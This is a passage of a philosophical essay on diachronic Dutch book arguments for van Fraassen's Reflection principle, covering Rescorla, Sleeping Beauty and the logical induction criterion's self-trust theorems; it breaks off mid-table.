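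The test has to give a different result for someone who violates conditionalization, so Briggs borrows David Lewis's assumption that the person can't be mistaken about her evidence. If she learns that the pressure in the pipe has dropped, the test covers only situations in which it has dropped, and she loses in all of them.

Mahtani pointed out a problem with this assumption in 2012. Suppose that Nora will notice tomorrow whether her credence is 0.8. Her evidence will then include that fact, so if her credence is 0.8, the test considers only situations in which it is 0.8. She loses in all of them, so the test finds her incoherent. But noticing her own credence doesn't make her distrust of the roofer any less sensible.

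Mahtani's objection defeats the test but not the distinction behind it. As Maher noted, taking LSQ violates conditionalization. Someone who only expects to take it has not yet mishandled any evidence, and she would be making a mistake if she ignored what she knows about the drug. Briggs has no way to identify this difference from the bets.

### Being wrong about one's own credences

In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Michael Rescorla looks for the difference in what the bettor and Nora know about her credences. If her credence reaches 0.8 tomorrow and van Fraassen's bettor wrongly thinks it hasn't, he won't offer the closing ticket, and she will win 70 cents if the roof is sound. Replying that he may know whatever she knows doesn't help, because Nora can be wrong about her own credences too. Rescorla's example is a defence lawyer who thinks his client is guilty but has convinced himself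 that he doesn't think so.

He therefore asks more of a sure loss. He models learning as becoming certain of one proposition from a list, exactly one of which is true. Lewis assumed that the person always becomes certain of the true one. Rescorla allows her and the bettor to become certain of the same false one, and he counts a loss as sure only if she would suffer it in those cases as well. He then has two theorems about people whose present credences obey the axioms:

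- A person who follows any updating rule other than conditionalization is open to a sure loss.
- A person who conditionalizes is not, even if she violates Reflection.

She is immune because she approves of the whole set of bets in advance. She thinks the opening bets are at least fair. She will accept a closing bet only if it is at least fair given what she has learned, and because she conditionalizes, she already considers it at least fair on the supposition that she learns this. She therefore doesn't expect to lose on the bets as a whole, as she would if they lost in every possible case.

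Someone can conditionalize and still violate Reflection at a given value. Suppose Nora's present credence that the roof needs replacing, given that her later credence in this is 0.8, is 0.6. If she becomes certain that her later credence is 0.8 and conditionalizes on that, her credence will be 0.6, so she will be certain of something false. She will then turn down the 80-cent ticket, and the bettor's plan will fail. If Rescorla had required that she learn only truths, she couldn't have conditionalized on this proposition, and van Fraassen's bets would have worked.

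Nora fears instead that the roofer will talk her into 80 percent confidence. Suppose he will do so if and only if he condemns the roof, and she now thinks his condemning it would justify only 60 percent. Then she expects to break the rule of conditionalization, and if she does, the other theorem applies to her. The bettor can make his tickets depend on what the roofer says instead of on what she believes, and he gains the same 10 cents even if he and Nora both mishear the roofer.

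Rescorla's theorems therefore show that a person who distrusts herself but then updates perfectly can't be exploited. If her distrust is accurate, she can still lose money because of how she changes her mind. This supports Briggs's view that the fault lies in the later change and not in expecting it. The theorems don't settle the spaghetti or Shangri-La cases, because Rescorla's model leaves out memory loss and the threat of it.

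He also considers someone who will in fact know her own credence tomorrow. If she violates Reflection, she loses, but he argues that the loss isn't sure from her point of view as long as she thinks she might misjudge her credence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the bets would work against someone who thought such a mistake impossible. He isn't worried, because no such person exists and he doubts that a version of Reflection restricted to her would face serious counterexamples. But the drug case appears to be one. If someone had perfect insight into her own mind, knew that she had it, and was about to take LSQ, she would still be right to doubt that she could fly. So imperfect self-knowledge isn't what makes the distrust reasonable, though it may block the betting argument.

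In *Reflection and conditionalization*, van Fraassen (2023) replied by defending principles that Rescorla rejects. He proposed judging coherence demands and updating policies by the practical requirements they have to meet. He allowed that Rescorla's results have value, but placed them on the border between formal epistemology and theories of cognition. The dispute seems to be more about whether norms of rational belief should make room for people who misread their own opinions than about the theorems.

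Zollman and Dorst (2024) show in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* how much depends on the link between credences and actions. They describe someone whose credence in heads is 1/2. If the coin lands heads, she will learn this and her credence will rise to 1, but if it lands tails, her credence will stay at 1/2. Her expected later credence is therefore 0.75, which violates even the average claim.

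She knows all this in advance, so if the coin lands tails, she should be able to work that out from still being unsure. Zollman and Dorst consider two reasons why she might not. She might be what they call unstable, and start to take seriously a possibility she had ruled out, that the coin landed heads and she failed to learn it. Or she might lack introspection, and not realise that she is unsure.

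If she posts her credences as prices, a bettor can exploit her without any other access to her beliefs. He can buy a heads ticket from her today for 50 cents and sell it back at tomorrow's price, which gains him 50 cents if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If he also sells her half a ticket on heads today for 25 cents, he gains 25 cents either way.

But she can see the price too. If she knows that she reliably posts her credences, she can infer from a price of 50 cents that she isn't certain of heads, and therefore that the coin landed tails. Zollman and Dorst find that when the person who lacks introspection posts prices, or when the bettor can respond to what she does, either she corrects herself, so that her violation of Reflection is short-lived, or he can exploit her. She is safe if he has to commit to all his offers beforehand. The unstable person is exploitable in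 all three arrangements.

Her distrust can last without exposing her to loss in every arrangement only if her actions are an unreliable guide to her credences. Zollman and Dorst think this may well be true of people, but they find it hard to say what a Dutch book against such a person would be. The prices she accepts would no longer reliably show her credences.

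## What the bettor may know and compute

Anyone who is unsure of something will lose to a bettor who knows the answer. If Nora has credence 1/2 that a coin landed heads and the bettor has already seen it, he can take the winning side for 50 cents and collect a dollar. Her loss shows only that he had more information. Betting arguments therefore usually require that the bettor know no more than the person he bets with. When the bets come at different times, he may use only what that person knows at the time of each offer.

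### Testing the rule on Reflection

Van Fraassen's three bets pass this test, because the bettor needs to know only Nora's credences. As long as she knows them too, he has no advantage over her.

The rule blocks the bets in the Shangri-La case. The bettor offered to buy your dollar ticket back for 50 cents because he knew you had come through the mountains, which you could no longer tell. If he must make the same offer in the city whichever way you came, his gain is no longer sure, because he gains 50 cents after a mountain journey but pays 50 cents for a worthless ticket after a sea journey.

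The rule does not stop the bettor in the case of the drug LSQ. You know today that you will take the drug, and tomorrow you may still remember taking it. Without knowing anything you don't, the bettor can buy a ticket from you for next to nothing that pays out if you can fly, then sell it back to you for 99 cents once you have taken the drug. The rule therefore allows a bettor to profit from a lapse you can foresee, though not from your ignorance.

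The rule also allows bets against two people. Briggs reports Christensen's comparison between a person who changes her mind and a pair who disagree, and van Fraassen's bets also work against the pair. Suppose Nora thinks her neighbour exaggerates as much as the roofer does. The bettor makes the two opening bets with her, about what the neighbour will believe, and sells the closing ticket to the neighbour. The sums are the same as before, and he makes 10 cents from the two of them together. He needs to know only their credences, which they could announce to everyone. So even when the bettor obeys the rule, a sure gain need not show that anyone is irrational.

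Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz devised a harder case, in which the players want the same thing. Three players pool their money, and each wears a black or white hat chosen by a fair coin. In the dark, each thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the hats don't all match, so $3 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $4 if they don't. When the lights come on, each player sees the other two hats, and at least one player must see two of the same colour. For that player the chance has fallen to 1/2, so $2 is now a fair price for the same ticket. A bookie who sells the group a ticket for $3 and buys it back for $2 makes $1.

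The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the bookie doesn't really offer these bets to every player. Several may say yes, but only one gets the bet. If everyone who said yes got it, the group would lose $3 when the hats all match and gain $1 when they don't, which averages to zero.

The choice of who gets the bet also matters to a player deciding whether to sell. Suppose she sees two matching hats. If her hat is different, she is the only player willing to sell, so the bookie must buy from her. If all three hats match, all three players are willing, and a random choice gives her only a one in three chance of being picked. Given that the bookie buys from her, the chance that the hats differ is therefore 3/4 again, and she should want $3. Whether she gets the bookie's offer depends on her hat, even if he knows nothing about it.

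### Sleeping Beauty and her bookie

Christopher Hitchcock relied on the knowledge rule in *Beauty and the Bets*, his 2004 article on the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. Some philosophers think her credence in heads should then be 1/2, and others think 1/3.

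Hitchcock used a diachronic Dutch book to argue that Beauty's waking credence in heads should be 1/3. Suppose it is 1/2. On Sunday a bookie charges her 75 cents for a ticket that pays $1.50 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, he charges her 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads.

| Beauty's gain | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday's ticket on tails | −75 cents | +75 cents |
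| Monday's ticket on heads | +50 cents | −50 cents |
| Tuesday's ticket on heads | no bet | −50 cents |
| Total | −25 cents | −25 cents |

This plan fails if her waking credence is 1/3. At each waking she will pay $1 for a ticket that pays $3 on heads, so she gains $2 if the coin lands heads and loses $1 twice if it lands tails. Adding a Sunday bet at even odds cannot make her lose in both cases.

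But a bookie who knew the day could also beat her if her credence in heads were 1/3. On Sunday he could sell her a ticket for $1.50 that pays $3 on heads. He could then buy a matching ticket from her for $1 on Monday and do nothing on Tuesday. She would lose 50 cents whether the coin landed heads or tails. The case for 1/3 therefore depends on excluding him. Hitchcock did so by having the bookie sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty. He also recognised that fairness depends on the whole process that brings bets to her. The bets would be no fairer if the bookie didn't know the day but an accomplice kept him away on Tuesdays.

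Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, accept that Beauty's fair betting odds yield 1/3 but deny that her credence should match those odds. This is somewhat plausible, because she makes the waking bet twice if the coin lands tails, so she would have a reason to ask for better odds even if she were only 50 percent sure of tails. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, are unconvinced by this criticism. They do have other serious worries about Hitchcock's argument, which suggest that it needs more than an equally informed bookie, and they offer a different Dutch book for 1/3 that is meant to avoid them.

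### Equal knowledge, unequal calculation

Suppose the bettor knows exactly what Nora knows but can calculate without limit. He can then work out a distant digit of pi and profit from her sensible credence of 1/10 in each possible value. He uses only information she also has, since the digit follows from a definition they both know.

Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with pointing out in 1990 that this makes the classical demand implausibly strong. A bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't in order to exploit her. To be safe from every such bookie, she would have to be certain of every logical truth, or "logically omniscient". No computer program can manage this even for arithmetic, because no program can decide which arithmetical sentences are provable.

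A reasoner who loses to a bettor with unlimited computing power is therefore no more at fault than one who loses to a bettor who has seen the coin. For the argument to apply to reasoners who have to work things out, it must limit the bettor's computation as well as his information. Ian Hacking, in 1967, and Eells both called for a weaker requirement of this sort. Garrabrant and colleagues supply one by considering only strategies that a computer can produce in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰.

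The bettor is limited to polynomial time partly for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit would give "dumber" reasoners that run faster. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls the choice of polynomial time "not crucial to the definition".

### The logical induction criterion

Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ, and will buy or sell the share at that price. These prices are her credences. They must come from a computer program, but the definition does not require them to obey the probability axioms.

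Meanwhile, a slow process proves sentences and publishes them. By day n it has published a finite set, Dₙ, and it never withdraws any. For example, Dₙ might contain every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The aim is for the reasoner to price sentences sensibly long before their proofs arrive.

A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. A bounded trader must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Each strategy is a formula that sets the number of shares to buy or sell using only prices up to and including that day's. For example, a strategy might buy whichever of φ and "not not φ" is cheaper and sell the other, in proportion to the price gap. Each order also records the cash paid or received, so it has a net value of zero at that day's prices. The trader makes money only if the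 shares turn out to be worth more than it paid, or if it can sell them for more later.

Garrabrant and colleagues use "worlds" to value the trader's holdings before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many plausible worlds are impossible. Until the proofs settle a distant digit of pi, for example, that digit is 3 in one plausible world and 4 in another. The definition therefore allows for uncertainty about mathematics. The trader's plausible net worths are the values of its holdings in each plausible world.

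Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, spending $5. At first, its plausible net worth ranges from −$5, if both sentences are false, to +$15, if both are true. Then a proof of "φ or ψ" appears. This rules out the worlds in which both are false, so the trader's net worth is at least $5 in every remaining world, even if neither φ nor ψ is ever proved.

A trader exploits the reasoner if its net worth, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof arrives, the trader might seem to be losing 50 cents on each share. Once it does, every share is worth a dollar, and the trader gains another 50 cents each day forever.

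A reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion, and so counts as a logical inductor, if no bounded trader exploits her.

A trader can exploit the reasoner in this sense without being sure of a gain. Suppose no proof ever settles φ, and its price starts at 50 cents and halves every day. A trader that buys one share a day spends less than a dollar in total, but after n days it holds n shares, each worth a dollar in the plausible worlds where φ is true. This counts as exploitation even though the trader may never collect anything. The criterion is therefore stricter in this respect than a ban on sure losses, because it also forbids the reasoner to let a trader build up unlimited possible gains from a limited stake.

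### How the algorithm finds its prices

Sentences about the reasoner's own prices look as if they might make this definition impossible to meet. For example, a sentence could be true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents. A trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at any price of 50 cents or more, when it is false. The trader would profit whatever price the reasoner set.

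Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each strategy to be continuous, so that a small change in prices produces only a small change in the order. A continuous trader could buy one share at 49 cents, sell one at 51 cents, and change its order gradually in between, trading nothing at exactly 50 cents. In effect, traders see prices only to a finite precision, which can be made finer but never perfect.

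Their algorithm uses continuity to find a price at which the trader has nothing to gain. Each price can be adjusted by adding the number of shares the trader orders at that price, then cutting the result off at 0 and 1. In the example, the trader orders one share at 40 cents, so the adjusted price is $1. At 50 cents the trader orders nothing, so the price is unchanged. With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of all the others, but Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that any continuous adjustment of this kind leaves some list of prices unchanged.

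At such a fixed point, there are three possibilities for each sentence:

- The trader orders nothing.
- The trader wants to buy, but the price is already $1.
- The trader wants to sell, but the price is already 0.

The trader can't make a profit in any of these cases, whichever sentences are true. The program searches by brute force for fractions close enough to a fixed point that the order on day n can't gain more than 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. These amounts add up to less than a dollar over all time, so this trader can't exploit the prices.

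The reasoner must withstand every bounded trader at once. It can list them by pairing every computer program with every polynomial time limit and ignoring any output that arrives late. It then combines them into one large trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a trading firm, adding one member each day. The firm runs copies of each member with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any order that might exceed the copy's budget. It gives the copy of member k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), which limits the firm's total possible loss to $2.

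If any member could exploit the prices, one of its budgeted copies could too. The firm holds a fixed fraction of that copy and can lose at most $2 on everything else, so its gains would also be unlimited. But the program sets prices so that the firm gains less than a dollar. So no member can exploit the prices, and they therefore form a logical inductor.

Van Fraassen's bettor designs his bets around Nora's credences, but under the bounded criterion the reasoner sees the bettors' strategies first and sets her prices in response. She also needs much more computing power than any one bettor. The two sides are therefore not on equal terms, unlike Beauty and her bookie in Hitchcock's treatment.

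### A trader that profits from drift

Suppose the price of a sentence keeps moving between 40 and 60 cents. A trader can buy one share at 40, wait, sell it at 60, and repeat. Its plausible net worth changes as follows:

| After | Cash | Net worth if the sentence is false | Net worth if it is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First purchase at 40 cents | −40 cents | −40 cents | +60 cents |
| First sale at 60 cents | +20 cents | +20 cents | +20 cents |
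| Second purchase | −20 cents | −20 cents | +80 cents |
| Second sale | +40 cents | +40 cents | +40 cents |
| Third purchase | 0 | 0 | +$1 |

The trader never risks more than 40 cents, and from the third purchase on it can't lose money overall. Each completed cycle adds 20 cents. If the cycles never stop, its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the reasoner. It doesn't have to estimate whether the sentence is true, and the sentence may never be proved or disproved.

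As described, though, the trader isn't continuous, because its order jumps from nothing to a whole share as the price reaches 40 cents. A continuous version holds at most one share. At 40 cents or less, it buys enough to bring its holding up to one share, and between 40 and 42 cents it buys a fraction of that amount that shrinks to zero at 42. At 60 cents or more, it sells everything it holds, and between 60 and 58 cents it sells a fraction that shrinks to zero at 58. It therefore sells every share for at least 16 cents more than it paid, and it never risks more than 42 cents.

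The same reasoning works whenever a sentence's price keeps returning to two different values. Garrabrant and colleagues use it to prove that a logical inductor's price for each sentence converges to a limit. The price may still swing between 40 and 60 cents a thousand times before it settles. The trader would then earn $200 on a stake of 40 cents, but this doesn't count as exploitation because the profit is finite.

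Drift can also recur across different sentences. Suppose that each day the reasoner prices a new sentence at 40 cents, and the price of each one later rises to 60. A trader can buy one share, sell it after the rise, and then buy a share of that day's new sentence. It must wait for each sale before buying again, or at least limit the number of shares it holds, because otherwise its possible losses might grow without limit. The self-trust theorems concern this second kind of drift, which doesn't require any single sentence's price to keep changing.

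The pattern must also be one that a bounded trader can detect. Suppose half of the sentences rise from 40 cents to 60 and the other half fall to 20, and no bounded trader can compute in advance which will rise. A trader that buys all of them breaks even on average. An unlimited bettor could work out which ones will rise, buy those, sell the others, and make 20 cents on every share. He can foresee each of the reasoner's changes of mind, but 40 cents is still a reasonable price for her to set, just as 1/10 is a reasonable probability for Nora to give the digit.

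| | Van Fraassen's ideal bettor | Bounded trader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | The reasoner's credences, including conditional ones | The day, and prices up to that day |
| Computation | No limit, though the three bets need only arithmetic | Polynomial in the number of the day |
| Number of bets | At most three | No limit |
| The reasoner's loss | A fixed amount, d(r − n) per ticket | No upper limit over time |
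| The bettor's own risk | None | Limited |

An ideal bettor can exploit a single violation of Reflection. Nora loses 10 cents because she distrusts one roofer on one evening, and on van Fraassen's argument that is enough to show she is incoherent. If a bounded trader made the same 10 cents and never found another chance, she would not violate the logical induction criterion. She violates it only if a bounded trader can detect a pattern in her mistakes and keep profiting from it without end.

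## What logical inductors believe about their later beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs. Their proof relies on the fact that no bounded trader can exploit the inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the wish for a stricter kind of self-trust to the time of David Hilbert, when mathematicians were looking for systems of logic that placed confidence in their own methods. Kurt Gödel showed that a system of formal proof can't have strong forms of this confidence, yet human mathematicians trust their future reasoning fairly well. A logical inductor working on a hard problem was meant to expect its later beliefs about the problem to be more accurate than its present ones.

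### Bets on its own prices

A program computes a logical inductor's prices, so the price of a sentence φ on day 100 is a mathematical fact that the deductive process can eventually prove by running the program. A trader can therefore buy a share today in the claim that φ's price on day 100 will be above 70 cents. This requires axioms strong enough to describe any computation, such as those of Peano arithmetic.

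The theorems also need prices for quantities, such as the later price itself. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1. The day-n estimate of X, written Eₙ(X), is the price of a bundle of n tickets that each pay 1/n dollars. The first ticket pays if X is above 0, the next if X is above 1/n, and so on:

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n−1)/n")]

If X is 0.73, for example, eight of the ten tickets in the day-10 bundle pay, for a total of 80 cents. The day-n bundle's payout is always within 1/n dollars of X, so by day 100 the error is at most a cent.

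Each theorem is about an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … or quantities X₁, X₂, X₃, …, which means that a program can write down the nth member in time polynomial in n, however hard it is to determine its truth or value. The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows, though the theorems don't bound the rate.

### Introspection

The first theorem, Introspection, is about what a logical inductor believes about its current prices. Let aₙ and bₙ be lower and upper limits that a trader could calculate from the prices by a continuous formula. For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero, there are errors εₙ that also shrink to zero, such that:

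- If Pₙ(φₙ) is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

The inductor becomes nearly certain of true claims about the range its price is in, and nearly certain that false ones are false. The theorem's guarantee does not apply when the price is within the margin of either end of the range.

To see why it holds, suppose φₙ has a price of 60 cents, but the claim that this price is between 50 and 70 cents sells for 90 cents. A trader can see the price of φₙ, so it can buy the claim and gain 10 cents when the deductive process proves it. If the inductor made such mistakes infinitely often, the trader would exploit it. The result needs a margin because a trader's orders must vary continuously with prices. As the price of φₙ approaches 50 cents, the trader has to reduce its order towards zero,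 so it can't profit reliably from mistakes about which side of 50 cents the price is on when the price is very close to 50.

Two related theorems put the same idea in terms of estimates:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₙ(φₙ)")

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₙ(Xₙ)")

The quotation marks mean that the inductor is estimating the output of a program, which it might not recognise as its own current price. The second theorem, Iterated Expectations, states that today's estimate of today's estimate is close to today's estimate. The arbitrage against drifting beliefs depends on this theorem.

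### The trade that prevents expected drift

A deferral function f gives, for each day n, a later day f(n), such as n + 1 or 2n. Write m for f(n). Expected Future Expectations states that

Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)")

or that today's estimate of a quantity is close to today's estimate of the later estimate.

Suppose a logical inductor's estimate of X today differs from the estimate it expects to have on day m. For example, the X contract, a bundle of tickets on X, costs 40 cents today, and the forecast contract, a bundle on the day-m estimate of X, costs 55 cents. A trader can buy the X contract, sell the forecast contract, and reverse both trades on day m.

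| Trader's cash | If the later estimate is 70 cents | If the later estimate is 20 cents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys the X contract today | −40 cents | −40 cents |
| Sells the forecast contract today | +55 cents | +55 cents |
| Sells the X contract on day m | +70 cents | +20 cents |
| Buys back the forecast contract on day m | −70 cents | −20 cents |
| Total | +15 cents | +15 cents |

On day m, the forecast contract pays that day's estimate of X, and by Iterated Expectations the inductor prices it at that estimate. The two prices therefore meet on day m, apart from a gap that shrinks to zero as n grows. After the last trade, the trader holds no shares, so it keeps the 15 cents whatever X turns out to be.

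If the trader had bought only the X contract, it would have relied on the inductor's forecast of a rise and lost 20 cents in the second case. By trading both contracts, it profits from the disagreement between the inductor's two current opinions, even if the forecast is wrong.

The trader takes a risk while it waits. There may be a plausible world in which X is 0 and the later estimate is 1, and the trader is down 85 cents in that world until the deductive process rules it out. These potential losses can add up if it opens a new position every day. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the danger with a trader that spends $1 every day n and gets back $2 on day 4n. By day 100 it has spent $100 and collected about $50, although every purchase eventually doubles its money. To avoid this, they have the trader cap the total size of its open positions and make new trades only as old ones pay off.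 If the gap keeps recurring, the trader then repeatedly gains 15 cents at limited risk.

The formal proof doesn't construct a trader for this theorem, but the trade is implicit in a more general result called Preemptive Learning. Roughly, if each contract in a sequence will always reach a certain price later, the inductor learns to price each one at least that high from the start. Otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high. Here, the contract is a package consisting of the X contract minus the forecast contract. It costs −15 cents today and about zero on day m, so the trader is paid 15 cents to take the package and later gives it up for about nothing.

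The later day can be very distant. A deferral function f must satisfy f(n) > n and be computable in time polynomial in f(n). For example, f(n) could be 2^(2^n), so that on day 10 the trade concerns a day whose number has 309 digits. As n grows, f(n) soon has too many digits for a trader to write out on day n, but the trader can write a short program that computes them. By day f(n), it has time to run that program and recognise that the day has come.

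### The average claim without coherence

A sentence can be treated as a quantity that is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The next theorem, No Expected Net Update, therefore follows almost immediately:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ("Pₘ(φₙ)")

This is the average claim, which holds for people who obey the probability axioms and are sure that they will conditionalize. A logical inductor needn't obey the axioms on any particular day. Suppose φₙ is the claim that a distant digit of pi is odd, and the inductor expects to have calculated the digit by day m. The price of φₙ on day m will be near $1 or near $0. If the inductor considers these outcomes equally likely, the price today must be about 50 cents.

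The standard derivation can't establish this result because it averages over two worlds, one of which is impossible. The trader finds its profit just by comparing two of today's prices that will later converge, so it doesn't need to consider possible worlds.

### Singling out some of the cases

The person who will believe Persi the magician completely also satisfies the average claim, though she expects to be overconfident whenever she becomes certain. The theorem called No Expected Net Update under Conditionals rules out this combination. Let w be a weight between 0 and 1 that a trader could calculate from the prices so far by a continuous formula, and let wₘ be its value on day m. Then

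Eₙ("Xₙ × wₘ") ≈ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ")

The weight picks out the cases of interest. With a weight of 1 in every case, this is just Expected Future Expectations again.

To apply it to a case like Persi's, suppose the inductor now gives equal probability to its later price for φₙ being $1 or $0, and gives the sentence only a 95 percent chance of being true if that price is $1. Let the weight be 0 when the later price is below 90 cents, 1 when it is above 95, and rise linearly in between. The contract on the left then costs 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5 cents, and the one on the right costs 0.5 × 1, or 50 cents.

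A trader buys the cheaper contract and sells the more expensive one. On day m, both contracts are worth $1 if the price of φₙ is $1 and nothing if it is zero. The trader gains 2.5 cents either way, which is also what van Fraassen's bettor makes from Persi's listener on each dollar ticket.

The theorem can be rearranged to resemble the key step in van Fraassen's later argument, that the expected profit from buying a ticket tomorrow at one's own later credence must be zero today:

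Eₙ("(Xₙ − Eₘ(Xₙ)) × wₘ") ≈ 0

Van Fraassen used a weight equal to 1 if the later credence is exactly r and 0 otherwise. He also made two assumptions, one about self-knowledge and one about the range of later opinions. Approximate versions of both hold for a logical inductor because no bounded trader can exploit it.

The weight can also be the later price itself, and this gives a result about accuracy. Let t be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, let x be today's price and y the later price, and write E for today's estimate. The last two theorems give E(y) ≈ x and E(t × y) ≈ E(y²). If the penalty for a price is the square of its distance from the truth, then

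E((t − x)²) − E((t − y)²) ≈ E(y²) − x² ≈ E((y − x)²)

The right-hand side is the expected square of the change in price, which can't be negative. So, up to a vanishing error, the inductor never expects its later price to be less accurate than its current one. For example, if its price is 0.3 now and has a 0.25 chance of becoming 0.9 and a 0.75 chance of becoming 0.1, it expects the penalty to fall from 0.21 to 0.09.

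### Self-Trust and the smoothed threshold

The theorem called Self-Trust applies the same method to cases in which the later price is above some threshold. It uses a weight that rises gradually:

- Ind_δ(x > y) = 0 if x is at most y
- Ind_δ(x > y) = (x − y)/δ if x is between y and y + δ
- Ind_δ(x > y) = 1 if x is above y + δ

With a threshold of 95 cents and a width δ of one cent, the weight is 0 at 95 cents, 0.5 at 95.5 cents, and 1 from 96 cents up. Writing Iₙ for Ind_δ(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ), where the width may change from day to day, the theorem states that

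Eₙ("φₙ × Iₙ") ≳ pₙ × Eₙ("Iₙ")

The sign ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. If the inductor gives the condition a probability that doesn't itself shrink to zero, dividing by Eₙ("Iₙ") shows roughly that

the probability now of φ, given that its later probability is above p, is at least p.

So even if the inductor now thinks φₙ is unlikely, it should price φₙ at 95 cents or more conditional on its later price of φₙ being above 95 cents.

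Suppose it doesn't. It thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the later price will be 97 cents, and that otherwise the price will be well below 95. Given a later price of 97 cents, it would now pay only 70 cents for φₙ. The contract on "φₙ × Iₙ" therefore costs 14 cents, and the contract on Iₙ costs 20. A trader buys one of the first and sells 0.95 of the second for 19 cents, gaining 5 cents. If the later price is 97 cents, the trader sells the first contract for 97 cents, buys back the 0.95 of the second for 95, and ends up with 7 cents. Otherwise both contracts become worthless and the trader keeps the 5 cents.

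### Why the threshold can't be sharp

The theorem would be false with a sharp threshold, though easier to understand. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day m will be below 50 cents", which standard techniques of mathematical logic allow. If the later price is 50 cents or more, φₙ is false. So on the supposition that the later price will be at least 50 cents, the inductor should price φₙ at zero today, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that it learns to do so. Self-trust with a sharp threshold would require a price of at least 50 cents on the same supposition.

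The reflection principle fails even more badly for this sentence. Supposing that your credence in it tomorrow will be 0.4, the sentence is true, so your credence today on that supposition should be 1, not the 0.4 that reflection requires. Supposing instead that it will be 0.6, the sentence is false and your credence should be 0. Reflection fails in the same way at every other value.

The Paradox Resistance theorem describes how a logical inductor prices sentences about their own current price. For a number p between 0 and 1, let χₙ be a sentence that is true if and only if Pₙ(χₙ) < p. Then Pₙ(χₙ) converges to p as n grows.

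If p is 0.8, traders gain by buying χₙ when its price is clearly below 80 cents and selling it when the price is clearly above, which pushes the price towards 80 cents. The price settles so close to 80 cents that traders can't tell which side it is on.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend who has a precise brain scanner and asks how likely you think it is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, your credence in this very claim will be below 80 percent. If you become confident that it will be, your credence should drop, and if you become confident that it won't be, your credence should rise. Your credence ends up so near 80 percent that you can't predict whether the scanner's reading will be below it.

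The sentences are then true about as often as their price indicates. A trader who buys at 80 cents gains 20 cents if the sentence is true and loses 80 if it is false, so it breaks even when 80 percent of the sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences keeps coming back close to 80 percent, though it needn't stay there.

If the inductor could determine its price exactly, it could determine whether χₙ was true, and no price strictly between zero and a dollar would make sense. The inductor can therefore price χₙ sensibly only because Introspection leaves a gap near the limits of a range.

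The same forces act on φₙ, because on day m it is a sentence about that day's own price. They hold its price very close to 50 cents, and by No Expected Net Update its price today is near 50 cents too. The smoothed theorem then gives sensible results at two nearby thresholds:

- With a threshold of 49 cents and a width of half a cent, the weight is 1 whenever the later price is above 49.5 cents. The inductor is nearly sure that it will be, so its estimate of φₙ under this condition is about 50 cents, which is above the threshold, as the theorem requires.
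- With a threshold of 50 cents, the weight is positive only when the later price is above 50 cents and φₙ is false. The left side of the theorem is therefore zero, so the estimated weight on the right must shrink to zero as well. This means that the inductor doesn't expect its later price to be noticeably above 50 cents.

The usual arbitrage fails with a sharp threshold because the two prices it relies on don't converge. Suppose a trader buys a share of "φₙ is true and its later price is at least 50 cents", which costs almost nothing because it is a contradiction. The trader also sells half a share of "the later price is at least 50 cents". That claim is the negation of φₙ, so a whole share costs about 50 cents and the trader receives about 25. On day m the inductor still can't determine which side of 50 cents its price is on, so the half share still costs about 25 cents and the trader can't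 profit by buying it back. If the trader waits for the deductive process to check the exact price, it either keeps the 25 cents or pays out 50 and loses 25. It breaks even on average if about half of the sentences are true.

The smoothed version preserves the inductor's trust in its later price whenever that price is clearly above the threshold. It also allows the inductor to believe that it can judge better than its later self what follows from an exact later price, as it does with φₙ.

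### How the theorems compare with Reflection

Both Reflection and the theorems for logical inductors tell a reasoner how to treat her later beliefs, but neither is stronger in every respect.

| | Reflection | Logical inductors | Which is stronger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
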